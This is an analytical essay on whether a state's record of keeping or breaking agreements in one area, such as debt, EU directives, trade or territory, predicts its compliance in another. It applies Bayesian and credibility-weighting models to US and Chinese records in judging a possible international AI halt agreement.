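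Credit rating agencies treat a government's seizure of foreign assets as a sign that it is more likely to default on its debt. Biglaiser, Lee and Yoo found in *Foreign asset expropriation and sovereign bond ratings in the developing world* (2025) that agencies tend to lower a government's bond rating after such a seizure.

### When one shock strains two promises

Indonesia is one of the rare countries that had a government debt crisis and expropriated investors at about the same time, during the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s. Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand also had currency and banking crises, but of the six Asian countries that MIGA compares, only Indonesia had a crisis over its government's foreign debt. Foreign loans and direct investment both fell sharply, then began to recover before the debt crisis was over. Downs and Jones would expect the debt crisis and the expropriations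 to coincide if one large shock made promises to lenders and investors harder to keep.

Default is more closely linked to restrictions on currency conversion than to expropriation. Governments often promise to let foreign investors convert their earnings into dollars and take them home, but a government running out of dollars will be tempted to break that promise as well as to stop paying its debts. In the debt crises of the 1970s and 1980s, governments facing default often restricted conversion. The rating agency Standard & Poor's still rated the two risks similarly in 2012, with a correlation of 0.83 across 128 countries.

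By then, governments were less likely to restrict currency conversion or transfers during a debt crisis. The rating agency Fitch found that nine of 12 debt crises in emerging markets ended in default, but only two led to any such restriction. MIGA connects this with the growth of global trade and private investment, during which far fewer countries imposed these controls. The same pressure can therefore lead governments to break two kinds of promise in one period but only one in a later period, once they have found other ways to cope. A correlation estimated from 1980s data would have overstated the risk of currency restrictions 20 years later.

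### Many countries and many agreements

Default and expropriation break only two kinds of promise. A study of many countries under many agreements can compare how much compliance depends on the country with how much it depends on the agreement. The more it depends on the country, the better a country's record under one agreement predicts its record under another.

Edith Brown Weiss, a lawyer, and Harold Jacobson, a political scientist, led an early project of this kind on environmental treaties. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Engaging Countries* (1999), which describes a talk on their book of that name, they wanted to learn how far countries comply with agreements they have joined and how to strengthen compliance. The book covers five agreements, including the World Heritage Convention and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. It examines eight countries, among them the United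 States and China, as well as the European Union (EU).

According to the synopsis at Blackwell's, compliance varied among countries, among treaties and over time. The variation among treaties is especially interesting because all five are environmental. The World Heritage Convention protects places such as ancient temples and nature reserves, while the Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals once common in refrigerators. The two put pressure on quite different people, so a country's "environmental record" may average its compliance with treaties that have little to do with each other.

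Nine parties and five agreements give at most 45 combinations to compare. That suits detailed case studies better than a statistical estimate of how much compliance varies by country and how much by treaty. The EU offers far more data because its members have had to implement thousands of common laws.

### Differences between EU members

Many EU laws are directives. A directive binds member states to an objective but lets them choose how to achieve it (Koenig and Luetgert 2009). Each government must write the directive into national law by a deadline, a step called transposition. Researchers can count how often governments miss the deadline, by country and by subject.

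The best-known case for differences between countries is *Complying with Europe* (2005), by Gerda Falkner and her colleagues. They studied six labour-law directives in the 15 countries then in the EU, and divided the countries into three "worlds of compliance". In the world of law observance, which included Denmark, Sweden and Finland, governments usually complied even when a directive conflicted with their own goals. In the world of domestic politics, which included Germany and Britain, they complied when a directive suited the politics of the day. In the world of neglect, which included Greece and Portugal, governments often did not act on a directive because officials gave it little attention.

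If this is right, a compliance record in one area predicts compliance in another better for some kinds of country than for others. Denmark's record on labour law should be a good guide to its record on pollution, because its habit of observing the law would apply to both. In Germany, the domestic politics of labour and pollution may have little in common, so its record on labour law should be a poor guide to its record on pollution.

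But all six directives concerned labour, so the study couldn't test whether the habits extended to other subjects. Haverland, Steunenberg and van Waarden (2011), in *Sectors at Different Speeds*, looked at 1,117 cases of transposition in five member states and eight policy sectors between 1978 and 2002. They found significant differences between sectors, and warned that these make it hard to generalise from studies of a single sector.

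Haverland and colleagues found that features of the directives themselves explained part of the difference. Directives in some sectors gave governments more time. Sectors also differed in the share of directives that came from the Council, where national ministers sit, rather than the European Commission, and in the kinds of national law that governments used to carry them out. A country that looks unreliable on transport may simply have faced shorter deadlines there.

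Studies of single sectors also find that governments often miss their deadlines. Haverland and Romeijn (2007) found that governments in Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Spain and Britain met the deadline in only 42.7 percent of nearly 300 social policy cases. In transport, Kaeding (2008) found that almost 70 percent of national legal instruments caused problems. The two figures measure slightly different things, so they can't show which sector was worse. Kaeding also found that the timing of general elections mattered, so, as with defaults, when a government fell short depended partly on passing events rather than on traits of the country or sector.

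There doesn't seem to be an agreed figure for how much of the variation in compliance is between countries and how much is between sectors. Dannwolf and Luetgert (2009), who studied 1,192 directives in nine countries, note that scholars have found patterns by country, by sector and by individual directive, but have used very different samples. A sample of similar countries will make sectors look important, and a sample of similar directives will make countries look important.

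Transposition is also an incomplete measure of compliance, because a government can pass a law on time and never enforce it. SSRC's *National Implementation and Compliance with International Environmental Accords* recounts how the workshop that launched Brown Weiss and Jacobson's project distinguished implementation, meaning the laws a state adopts to carry out an agreement, from compliance.

Tanja Börzel avoids part of this problem in *Why Noncompliance* (2021) by studying the cases that the European Commission brings against member states for violating EU law. She explains violations by a state's power, its administrative capacity and how politically controversial a law is at home. Power and capacity change slowly and affect a state's conduct in every sector, while controversy varies from law to law. She finds that violations are concentrated in areas where the EU tries to protect citizens'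 rights, and that some governments that loudly criticise the EU have better records than others that support it. A government's attitude to an agreement can therefore be a poor predictor of its compliance.

The EU research gives good reason to think that a country's compliance in one subject somewhat predicts its compliance in another. But much of that link may reflect how well its ministries work. A government that is always late with its directives might also be slow to carry out the paperwork of an arms treaty, but its lateness is weak evidence of whether it would build forbidden weapons in secret. The EU also has a court that can fine its members, which few other international agreements have.

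### States choose their promises

Most treaties bind only the states that join them, and states mostly join agreements they expect to keep. This selection effect can seriously distort comparisons of their compliance records.

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that many treaties ask for little more than their members would have done anyway. They called the change a treaty requires its "depth", and reasoned that deeper agreements give members more reason to cheat and so need stronger enforcement. High compliance with shallow agreements can't show how states would behave under deep ones. The paper was a reply to scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had observed that states keep most of their treaties even though few carry serious penalties, and inferred that penalties were not very important.

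If some states are much less trustworthy than others, a bad record on trade can be a strong warning about arms. Suppose 50 states are trustworthy and break any demanding agreement with probability 0.1, while another 50 are untrustworthy and do so with probability 0.7. If each has a demanding trade agreement and a demanding arms agreement, 40 states will break the trade agreement. Of those 40, 25 (63 percent) will also break the arms agreement, compared with 15 (25 percent) of the other 60.

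Now suppose the untrustworthy states sign only arms agreements that require nothing of them, so they never break one, while the trustworthy states still sign demanding ones. Only about 1 percent of the states that broke their trade agreements will break their arms agreements, compared with about 8 percent of the rest. The states with bad trade records now have better arms records, although no state has become more or less trustworthy. If one of the untrustworthy states later signed a demanding arms agreement under pressure, it would probably break it, and its clean arms record would not have predicted this.

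One dispute over the selection effect concerned Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, which lets members accept an obligation not to restrict payments for ordinary trade and services. Beth Simmons found in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) that governments that had accepted this obligation were less likely to impose such restrictions. She concluded that the legal commitment helped deter them.

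Jana von Stein objected in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the governments that accepted the obligation already differed from the others, partly in ways researchers can't observe directly. After using a statistical method meant to account for those hidden differences, she found that the commitment itself had little effect. The obligation mostly separated governments that were ready to comply from those that weren't.

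Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered that a treaty can both screen and constrain its members. They criticised the assumptions behind von Stein's method, compared governments that had accepted the obligation with similar ones that had not, and still found a difference in conduct. Neither approach fully solves the problem, because their comparison could match governments only on measured characteristics and von Stein had to make strong assumptions about unmeasured ones. Both sides accept that states which take on an obligation may differ from those that don't.

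An AI halt agreement would require the United States and China to depart far from what they would otherwise do, because both are investing heavily in the systems it would limit. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom call such agreements deep. A state's record of keeping modest agreements it chose freely is therefore weak evidence about whether it would keep this one.

The selection effect distorts some of the evidence on conduct less than the rest. EU governments must carry out many directives even if they voted against them, so they can't avoid every law they would find hard to keep. Nearly all governments, whatever their character, borrow abroad and admit some foreign companies. Records are less reliable evidence when they come from treaties that states can freely decline, which include most treaties on arms and the environment.

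Lenders and investors also affect which promises a state has the chance to break. Tomz and Wright cite research in which countries took an average of 4.7 years to regain access to foreign credit after a default. During that time they had fewer new loans on which to default, so their good behaviour was partly due to lenders' caution. A similar caution among foreign companies probably doesn't explain the lack of a short-run link between default and expropriation. Companies might have stayed out of countries that had just defaulted, leaving their governments less to seize, but Eden and colleagues found no systematic relationship between expropriations and the amount of foreign investment in a country.

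## How much should a record in one area change an estimate in another?

Of the countries that Tomz and Wright classified, 46 percent seized foreign property at some point, compared with 63 percent of those that defaulted. So someone who knew only that a country had defaulted should have put the probability that it had also seized foreign property 17 percentage points higher. Few pairs of issue areas have data this good, so a government judging a treaty partner usually has to use rougher estimates to decide how much to revise its view.

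### One breach

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, specifies how much evidence should change a belief. Suppose a government thinks a prospective partner is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, then learns that the partner once broke a trade agreement. Suppose also that unreliable states commit this kind of breach with probability 0.6 and reliable states with probability 0.4. Among 50 states of each kind, 30 unreliable ones and 20 reliable ones would commit it. Thirty of the 50 violators are unreliable, so the government should raise its estimated probability that the partner is unreliable from 50 percent to only 60 percent.

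The forecast for the new agreement changes even less. If unreliable states have a 50 percent chance of breaking it and reliable states a 20 percent chance, the estimated risk of a breach rises from 35 to 38 percent. That increase might sway a government that was almost undecided, but it would sway few others.

How informative the breach is depends on the ratio between the first two probabilities, here 1.5, and not on how common the breach is. If 6 percent of unreliable states and 1 percent of reliable ones would commit it, the ratio is 6 and the estimate rises from 50 to 86 percent. Crupi (2009) points out that evidence can strongly support a hypothesis under which it is unlikely, as long as it is even less likely under the alternative. Two analysts can therefore agree on every fact about a breach and still draw different conclusions, because they disagree about how often a reliable state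 would have done the same thing, a figure that critics of a state's record rarely give.

The new estimate also depends on the starting belief. After a breach with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, a government that saw a 90 percent chance that its partner was unreliable should raise that to 93 percent. One that saw a 10 percent chance should raise it to 14 percent, so the two governments will still disagree almost as much as before.

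A breach of a trade agreement is mainly evidence about reliability on trade, although the example so far has treated reliability as a single trait. Suppose 90 percent of states that are unreliable on trade would commit a certain breach, compared with 10 percent of other states. The breach would raise the estimated probability that a state is unreliable on trade from 50 to 90 percent. Suppose also that 55 percent of states that are unreliable on trade are unreliable on arms, compared with 45 percent of other states. The estimate for arms would then rise only from 50 to 54 percent. Better evidence about the trade breach would change this little, because even certainty that the state is unreliable on trade would raise the estimate for arms only to 55 percent.

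### A record in several areas

Most states have records in several areas, and a simple model shows how much these records together can change an estimate for another area. The model treats a state's reliability in any area as the sum of two parts. One is common to every area, such as the patience in Guzman's theory or the competence of the state's civil service. The other is specific to the area, such as the steel industry's influence on trade policy.

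Let S be the variance across states of the shared part, and U the variance across states of the specific part. The model assumes that the two parts are independent, that a state's specific parts in different areas are independent of each other, and that S and U are the same in every area. If Downs and Jones are right that defections are often only weakly correlated across treaties, S is small compared with U.

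Suppose an observer knows a state's reliability in k areas perfectly and takes the average. The shared part is the same in every area, so averaging leaves it alone, but the specific parts partly cancel out. The average therefore has a variance of S + U/k. To forecast the state's reliability in a new area, the observer should start from the average for all states and move part of the way towards this state's own average. The best fraction to move is the weight:

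weight = S / (S + U/k)

Multiplying the weight by S/(S + U) gives the share of the variation between states in the new area that the forecast explains. The table shows the results for two pairs of values.

| Other areas observed | Weight if S = 0.2, U = 0.8 | Variation explained | Weight if S = 0.5, U = 0.5 | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 43% | 9% | 75% | 37.5% |
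| 10 | 71% | 14% | 91% | 45% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 20% | 100% | 50% |

Suppose states keep an average of 80 percent of their demanding commitments in every area, and one state has kept only 50 percent on trade. With a weight of 20 percent, the forecast for arms falls by a fifth of the 30-point gap, from 80 to 74 percent. With a weight of 50 percent, it falls to 65 percent. If the state had averaged 50 percent over three areas, the two forecasts would fall further, to about 67 and 57.5 percent.

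A bad record in three areas therefore justifies a noticeable change in the forecast even when S is only 0.2, but the forecast is still poor. Explaining 9 percent of the variation reduces the typical error by only about 4 percent compared with using the average for all states. Even explaining 37.5 percent reduces it by only about a fifth.

Insurers use the same kind of weight to decide how far a customer's own claims should change the premium. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* describes a method that gives the customer's past losses a weight between 0 and 1 and gives the remaining weight to the average for similar customers. The customer's own record gets more weight when customers differ more from one another, when each customer's losses vary less from year to year, and when there are more years of data.

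The insurers' formula can be written as k / (k + K), where K is U divided by S. If S is 0.2 and U is 0.8, K is 4, so an observer needs records from four other areas before the state's own average should count as much as the average for all states. If S and U are equal, one area is enough.

But an insurer uses a customer's past losses to forecast future losses of the same kind, so with enough years of data it can learn the customer's expected losses almost exactly. A government that uses trade, debt and environmental records to forecast conduct on arms can't do that, however long the records are, because part of that conduct is specific to arms control and can't be learned from the other areas. The explained share therefore never exceeds 20 percent in the first case or 50 percent in the second.

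### Finding realistic values

The values of S and U in the table are illustrative. To estimate them for treaties, researchers would need to score the same large group of states in several issue areas and count only occasions when the state had something to gain from a breach.

Psychologists do something similar to judge how well a person's performance on a few tasks predicts their performance in general. *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed‐effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement* (Rast and Clayson, 2026) describes the standard method. Researchers give the same people several tasks and separate the variation due to lasting differences between people from the variation due to how particular people do on particular tasks. They then calculate how much more reliable the scores would be with more tasks. The formula is the same as the one for the weight, with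 people in place of states and tasks in place of issue areas.

Tomz and Wright's data on default and expropriation give a rough value of 0.42 for the correlation between two areas. Nearly 70 percent of the countries either did both or did neither, compared with about 49 percent expected if the two were unrelated. In the model, the correlation between two areas equals S/(S + U), so S would be 0.42 and U would be 0.58. A record in one area would then explain about 17 percent of the variation in another, and records in three areas would explain about 29 percent.

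The true value for trade and arms is probably lower, because default and expropriation both break promises to foreign investors. It also depends on the forecast period. The correlation of 0.42 comes from 76 years of history, but Eden and colleagues found no correlation in the short run. S might be moderate for a forecast over the next 50 years and close to zero for one over the next two.

Haverland and colleagues' study of EU directives compared states across several sectors, as the model requires, but it covered only five member states, which is too few to show how much states in general differ.

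S also depends on what the observer already knows. Suppose S and U are both 0.5, but three fifths of the shared part reflects wealth and political institutions, which the observer can see without looking at any compliance record. S then falls to 0.2, and a record in one area would explain about 8 percent of the remaining variation in another, instead of the 25 percent in the table. For the same reason, a value of S estimated from rich and poor countries together could exaggerate how much an observer can learn from a record about the differences between great powers.

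The model also assumes that the observer knows each state's reliability in the old areas perfectly. Downs and Jones warn that information about compliance with many agreements is extremely poor and often comes from the states themselves. If errors in the records add 0.4 to the specific variance of 0.8, records in three areas explain about 7 percent of the variation instead of 9. Rast and Clayson are mainly concerned that some tasks produce more erratic scores than others, so a single figure for all tasks can mislead. The same is likely true of issue areas. A long record on trade probably deserves more weight than an alliance record that depends on one or two wars.

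### What breaks the sum

Under Bayes' rule, an observer can multiply the ratios for separate breaches only if the breaches are independent once the observer knows whether the state is reliable. Five independent breaches, each with a ratio of 1.5, would raise a 50 percent estimate that the state is unreliable to 88 percent. But if one domestic law violates five trade agreements, so that any state that committed the first breach would also have committed the other four, the estimate should rise only to 60 percent, as it would after one breach.

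*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) reports experiments in which many people mistakenly counted overlapping pieces of information as independent. The paper links this to the telling and retelling of news stories. A single breach that ten commentators mention can easily feel like ten breaches.

Breaches in different areas can also share a cause. Suppose S is 0.2 and U is 0.8, but a long recession has made the specific parts in three old areas correlate at 0.5. The average record in those areas then explains about 5 percent, instead of 9 percent, of the variation in a new area that the recession doesn't affect. If the recession does affect the new area, the old breaches become more informative than the model implies, for the reason Downs and Jones gave.

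Another error arises because breaches attract more attention than compliance. Suppose a state had 20 occasions to break its commitments and kept them on 16. An observer who hears of all four breaches but only four of the cases of compliance would estimate the state's compliance rate at 50 percent, when it is really 80. Memory may add to the problem, since Johnson and Tierney (2019) argue in *Bad World* that international actors remember past failures more readily than successes.

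An observer could correct for the missing cases, but many people don't. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke 2017) reports an experiment in which students earned money for estimating an unknown number. Each student received one clue, as did five computer players. The clues were then divided into those above 100 and those below, and students saw mainly the clues on their own side. They knew the rules, so they could work out that a hidden low clue would be about 70 on average.

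In one round, a participant with a clue of 130 saw three others, of 130, 150 and 110, while two low clues remained hidden. Someone who ignored the hidden clues would have answered 130, and someone who allowed for them would have answered 110. The correct number was 106. Across the rounds, some participants corrected fully, but many answered exactly as if the hidden clues didn't exist. Most gave sensible answers once Enke drew their attention to the hidden clues, but learning that other people disagreed with them made little difference. This suggests that analysts would do better if asked to list the occasions when a state could have broken its word and didn't, and that arguing with a colleague who disagrees might help less.

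Secrecy distorts the record in the state's favour. If a state broke its commitments on ten of 20 occasions but only two breaches came to light, it would seem to have complied 90 percent of the time. Disputes over tariffs are usually public, while a secret weapons programme may stay hidden for decades, so a state's arms record may look better than its trade record even if its conduct on arms was worse.

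The last common mistake is to examine one state's record without comparing it with other states' records. The model starts from the average for all states, so a state's record changes the forecast only if it differs from that average. Suppose a state has kept 60 percent of its demanding trade commitments. If other states kept 80 percent on average, a weight of 20 percent would lower the forecast for arms by four points. If they also kept 60 percent, the forecast shouldn't change, and if they kept only 40 percent, it should rise.

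### Tests for a past breach

Before a government lets an old breach affect its judgement of a new agreement, it can ask five questions.

- Would the pressure that led to the breach also affect the new agreement? A recession that led a government to raise tariffs would put little pressure on a weapons treaty that is cheap to keep.
- Did the state value the old agreement more than it would value the new one? If so, the breach is a worse sign.
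- Did the state choose to break the agreement, or was it unable to comply? A reliable government would also have failed if compliance was impossible, so the ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1. The failure is still relevant if the new agreement would demand the same capacity.
- How likely was the state to be caught? A government that openly breaks a rule and accepts the penalty hasn't shown that it would cheat in secret. By the same reasoning, years of good behaviour under close inspection are weak evidence about an agreement that partners can't easily check.
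- Did the same officials or firms have to comply? A trade ministry's failure to restrain steelmakers tells a partner little about how an army would treat a limit on missiles. It would be more informative if the same ministry had to enforce the new agreement, or if the companies that evaded the old rules would also have to obey the new ones.

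## What do the trade and territorial records of the United States and China show?

In *China, the United States, and Global Order* (2011), Rosemary Foot and Andrew Walter compared the two countries in five areas: the use of force, nuclear non-proliferation, climate change, financial regulation, and the International Monetary Fund's oversight of exchange rates and other economic policies. For each area, they set out the international norms and traced how closely American and Chinese behaviour had matched them.

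They found that since Mao's death China had moved from low towards higher consistency with the norms in four of the five areas. The exception was economic oversight, where China resisted outside pressure as it became more important to the world economy. The United States had promoted many of the norms itself but followed them selectively. In a discussion between the book's reviewers and authors (Xia, Dai and colleagues, 2012, *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 18*), the reviewer Miles Kahler expected Americans to be uncomfortable with the conclusion that China had converged on global norms more than their own country had.

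In financial regulation, China complied better than the United States, contrary to the usual expectations. In 2004 the Basel Committee, a group of national bank regulators, agreed on new rules for banks. According to Foot and Walter, conflict between American interest groups kept the United States from implementing them, while Congress and successive administrations weakened the agencies that supervised lenders. China applied the Basel standards relatively well to its major banks. Kahler notes that state-owned banks supported the standards because they had international ambitions.

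But norms are broader than promises. A state can depart from a norm on climate change without breaking its word, as the United States did when it signed the Kyoto Protocol and never ratified it. Kahler asked why the book didn't use rules or agreements as its benchmark, and its authors replied that disputes over rules can be understood only through the norms behind them. Kahler also thought that leaving out human rights made China look better than it should, and that the secrecy of Chinese politics made China's conduct hard to judge. The book is therefore better evidence of how much each state's behaviour varies than of which state keeps its promises more often.

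An earlier book, published in 2006, graded China alone, based on which treaties it had joined, whether it had passed laws to carry them out, and how far it cooperated with outside scrutiny. China received a B+ for trade, a B for arms control, a B– for human rights and a C for environmental protection. The author admitted that the grades were arbitrary, but they are a useful corrective because China did best in trade, the area American critics now cite as proof of its bad faith. However, China had joined the WTO only in 2001, and the hardest of its obligations were still to come.

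Johnston (2019), in *China in a World of Orders*, distinguishes several international orders, including military affairs, human rights, trade, the environment and information. He finds that China supports some, opposes others and partly supports the rest, and he argues against judging it by its attitude to a single American-led order. His finding is about support rather than compliance, but it fits the 2006 grades. A prediction of China's conduct on the environment based on its conduct on trade would have been too optimistic.

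A state's conduct can also change within a single issue area. According to The National Interest's *How China Sees World Order*, China helped block a binding climate treaty at Copenhagen, then five years later made an agreement with the United States that led to the Paris accord. Jones and Yeo (2022) argue that as China has grown stronger, it has started to choose when to comply with core treaties, as strong powers do. Kahler predicted in 2012 that a more powerful China would be no more consistent than the United States, and probably less. If that is right, a partner should give less weight to how China behaved in the 1990s, when it had more to lose from defying others.

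### The missed purchase targets

In the Phase One trade deal of January 2020, China promised to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. It bought about 57 percent of the promised total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. Bown (2022) calculated in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* that China bought none of the additional amount. It could still reach 57 percent because the promised total included purchases at the 2017 level.

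Although large, this apparent breach does badly on the tests for whether a past breach matters to a new agreement. The pandemic began within weeks of the signing, and Bown concludes that governments shouldn't make deals that an unforeseen shock would make impossible to fulfil. He told Semafor in May 2026 that the commitments had been "completely unrealistic". A reliable government would probably have missed them too, so missing them is weak evidence of unreliability.

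Some of China's own choices widened the shortfall in its purchases. The Congressional Research Service partly blames China's efforts to find other suppliers of food and energy. But most American tariffs stayed in place after the deal, so China may have valued the deal less than it would value an AI agreement that also restrained its main rival. Anyone could track China's purchases in published trade statistics, so the shortfall is not evidence of whether China would cheat in secret.

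Economic conditions can also cause a country to break a promise to buy things. It may import too few aircraft, for example, because its airlines have no passengers. It is much harder to see how a recession could force a government to break a promise not to train a forbidden AI model, although the government might be unable to stop a company from training one.

Other parts of the Phase One deal have more in common with an AI halt agreement. China promised not to pressure foreign companies, formally or informally, to hand over their technology. It also promised not to support acquisitions of foreign companies aimed at obtaining technologies that its industrial plans prioritise. Both promises concern technology that the government considers strategic, and an official can break the first by privately pressuring a company that needs a licence. A well-documented pattern of such breaches would justify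 much more distrust than a shortfall in soybean purchases.

There is less evidence about these promises. China revised its laws on technology transfer after American and European complaints, but Zhou, in *The Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China*, warns that outsiders will find it hard to monitor how officials apply them. In October 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into whether China had carried out the whole agreement (USTR, 2025). China's commerce ministry rejected the charge, according to *China dismisses US remarks on phase-one trade deal* (Wang, 2026). The investigation still had no published finding when the Congressional Research Service updated its briefing in May 2026. The accusation most relevant to AI is therefore the hardest to check, unlike the best-documented failure, which is the least relevant.

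### American tariffs and the missing judges

From 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 7.5 to 25 percent on about $370 billion of Chinese imports. In 2020 a WTO panel ruled that some of these tariffs broke American commitments. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which needs three judges to hear a case. The body had only one left because the United States had blocked new appointments, so the ruling never took effect.

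Inability cannot explain this conduct. It was also completely open, so, like the missed purchases, it is poor evidence about secret cheating. But the reason for the conduct should worry a partner in an AI agreement.

According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials wanted to act against the sectors in China's "Made in China 2025" plan, such as electric vehicles, before Chinese companies produced or exported on a large scale. They believed that ordinary trade remedies would come too late to stop China from dominating the market. The United States thus broke a trade rule partly because it feared losing a technological lead to China. An AI halt agreement would come under the same pressure whenever American officials suspected that China was catching up. By Downs and Jones's reasoning, the tariffs are more informative about AI than an ordinary dispute over bananas or steel.

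American officials would object that China started the dispute by forcing companies to give up technology and stealing trade secrets, and that the WTO's case-by-case procedure couldn't deal with practices so widespread. Some of those practices were also outside WTO rules or not clearly covered by them. This reasonably explains why the United States lost patience, but it does little to reassure China. A government that abandons a rule because it believes the other side is exploiting it could do the same under an AI agreement, and its belief might be wrong.

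The tariffs are also hard to blame on Donald Trump alone. Joe Biden, a president from the other party, kept most of them and in 2024 raised some, with increases of 25 to 100 percent on goods such as electric vehicles and semiconductors.

The same standard applies to China, which answered the American tariffs with its own on $110 billion of trade. China has also copied the tactic of blocking an unfavourable ruling by appealing to a body that can't hear the case. Zhou describes how the United States and the EU did this first, and how China followed after losing a case over American restrictions on its solar products.

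### A statement about the Spratly Islands

President Xi said at the White House in September 2015 that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, where it was building artificial islands on reefs. China later placed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on some of these islands. It describes such deployments as defensive measures on its own territory.

Xi's public statement of intention was not part of a treaty and did not define "militarise", so it was a weaker commitment than a tariff limit that a state has accepted in writing. Governments often abandon stated intentions, and a reliable state might well have done the same. China had also signed a declaration with its South-East Asian neighbours in 2002 that called for self-restraint in the disputed waters, but it was not legally binding either.

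Even so, the episode resembles an AI halt in ways that the missed purchases don't. A runway can serve rescue planes or fighter jets, just as a data centre can serve ordinary customers or train a forbidden model. China could build in small steps, none of which clearly marked the start of militarisation. The top leaders and armed forces who decided whether to militarise would also have a say in any agreement on advanced AI, whereas the trade officials who counted soybean imports probably wouldn't.

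Commercial satellites photographed the construction, so China must have expected other governments to notice. It went ahead anyway, which suggests that it valued the bases more than whatever trust it lost. A partner can't assume that detection alone would deter China from breaking an AI agreement if it valued the gain as highly.

The main difference is sovereignty. China considers the islands its own territory, and a government that retreats on territory risks looking weak at home. China has no comparable claim to train a particular model. A halt on training would also bind the United States, whereas restraint in the Spratlys would have left Vietnam and the Philippines holding reefs that China claims.

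The United States has treated an international court much as China treated the tribunal in The Hague, though it has no close equivalent of China's artificial islands. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated international law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and supporting armed rebels there. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. It cannot breach the convention that the tribunal in The Hague applied to China, because the Senate never ratified it, so a simple count of breaches would make the United States look more compliant just because it stayed out.

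### Rulings obeyed and borders settled

China's record of complying after it loses trade cases is better than its critics imply. By October 2021, other WTO members had brought 47 complaints against it, covering 34 separate matters. Zhou examined the 27 that had ended, 15 by settlement and 12 by ruling. He found only one major failure to comply, over the right to import films, for which China compensated the United States with greater access to its market.

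Zhou considers this record better than those of the other leading members. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free trade, reached a similar conclusion and noted that the United States and the EU have ignored several rulings. But it pointed out that rulings can't show whether China complies in general, because they cover only what other governments choose to challenge.

The United States has complied with many rulings too. It ended its 2002 steel tariffs, which Brewster used to question Guzman's theory, within a month of the WTO's final decision against them, when the EU was about to retaliate. The United States had faced 156 complaints by October 2021, more than three times as many as China, but it had belonged to the WTO for six years longer and it imports a great deal. A count of its defeats should therefore take into account that other members had more opportunities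 to bring complaints against it.

How the two states comply matters as much as how often. China's dispute over car parts lasted about three and a half years, during which it kept charges that favoured its own producers. By the time it removed them, its car industry was the second largest in the world. The WTO doesn't make a losing state pay for past harm, so a breach can be profitable even if the state eventually obeys. Zhou stresses that every member can use this loophole. The United States used it to keep applying "zeroing", a calculation method that tends to inflate duties on cheap imports, despite a series of rulings against the practice.

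China has also repeated breaches after correcting them. It lifted its illegal limits on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, after losing a case. About a year later the United States and the EU challenged the same kind of limits on other raw materials, and China removed those too. In 2025, during a new tariff fight with the United States, it restricted rare earth exports again by requiring licences.

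So a good WTO record mostly shows that a state will stop doing something after a court has ruled against it. That is valuable in trade, where a few years of unfair charges on car parts do limited damage, but far less reassuring in AI, where a state that trained a forbidden system for three years and then stopped would still have the system. Zhou also finds that China usually complied when doing so suited its own reforms. Ending subsidies for wind-power equipment, for example, did little harm to its industry. By Guzman's reasoning, compliance that requires so little sacrifice is weak evidence that a state will make a large one. Many states would have complied in these cases, so they deserve less weight as evidence, just as the missed purchase targets do if few states could have met them.

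China's land borders are a harder test, because giving up territory is painful for any government. In *Strong Borders, Secure Nation* (2008), the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel studied 23 territorial disputes China has had since 1949. China offered compromises in 17, usually accepting less than half of the disputed land, and used force in six.

Fravel explains many of the compromises by unrest in regions such as Tibet and Xinjiang, which made the government willing to give up land in return for its neighbours' help in controlling the frontier. China made almost no concessions over offshore islands and none over Taiwan, which it regards as part of the nation. Territory therefore isn't a single issue area. China's conduct over the Spratlys would have been a poor guide to how it would treat Kazakhstan, and vice versa.

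China's border settlement with Russia may be the most encouraging case for an AI agreement. Chinese and Soviet troops fought over the border in 1969, when both countries had nuclear weapons, yet agreements in 1991 and 2004 settled it, and China has not reopened the dispute. Relations had improved greatly by then, so the case is better evidence that China can keep a bargain with a former enemy than that it would keep one with a current rival. China's record with India is less encouraging. Their border remains unsettled, and India accuses China of violating agreements from the 1990s by massing troops there in 2020.

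### Habit or circumstance?

These cases can be read as evidence that both states are opportunists that sign agreements, take the benefits and break the rules when the gain exceeds the penalty. Zhou expects China to keep putting its domestic goals ahead of WTO rules when they conflict. He also quotes the political scientist Jacqueline Krikorian, who wrote that the United States had either ignored WTO decisions or carried them out in ways that minimised their effect. If so, a partner should expect the same conduct under an AI agreement, where the gain from cheating could be much larger.

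Alternatively, each breach may have come from a pressure specific to its subject. The United States has protected industries that lobby for protection, and China has defended its claims to islands and its control over films. If AI creates no pressure comparable to the steel lobby or the Spratly claims, these cases are of little use in predicting whether either state would comply with an AI agreement.

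An opportunistic government would break rules on any subject where the penalty is small, while one under pressure from particular groups would break them mainly on issues those groups care about. The trade record fits the second pattern fairly well. Most WTO disputes concern duties on cheap or subsidised imports, which governments usually impose at the request of domestic producers. China's one major failure to comply came where state film companies resisted change. But both states have also used slow procedures to prolong profitable breaches in cases that have little else in common, which looks like opportunism.

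Both readings are probably partly right, but the second is less reassuring than it seems, because AI does have domestic lobbies. The companies that a halt would restrict are rich and influential, and the American banks' resistance to the Basel rules shows that such companies can obstruct an agreement their own government negotiated. In China, the large banks helped compliance because they wanted to expand abroad. Chinese AI companies might support a halt if it won them access to foreign markets, or oppose it if they thought they were about to overtake their American competitors.

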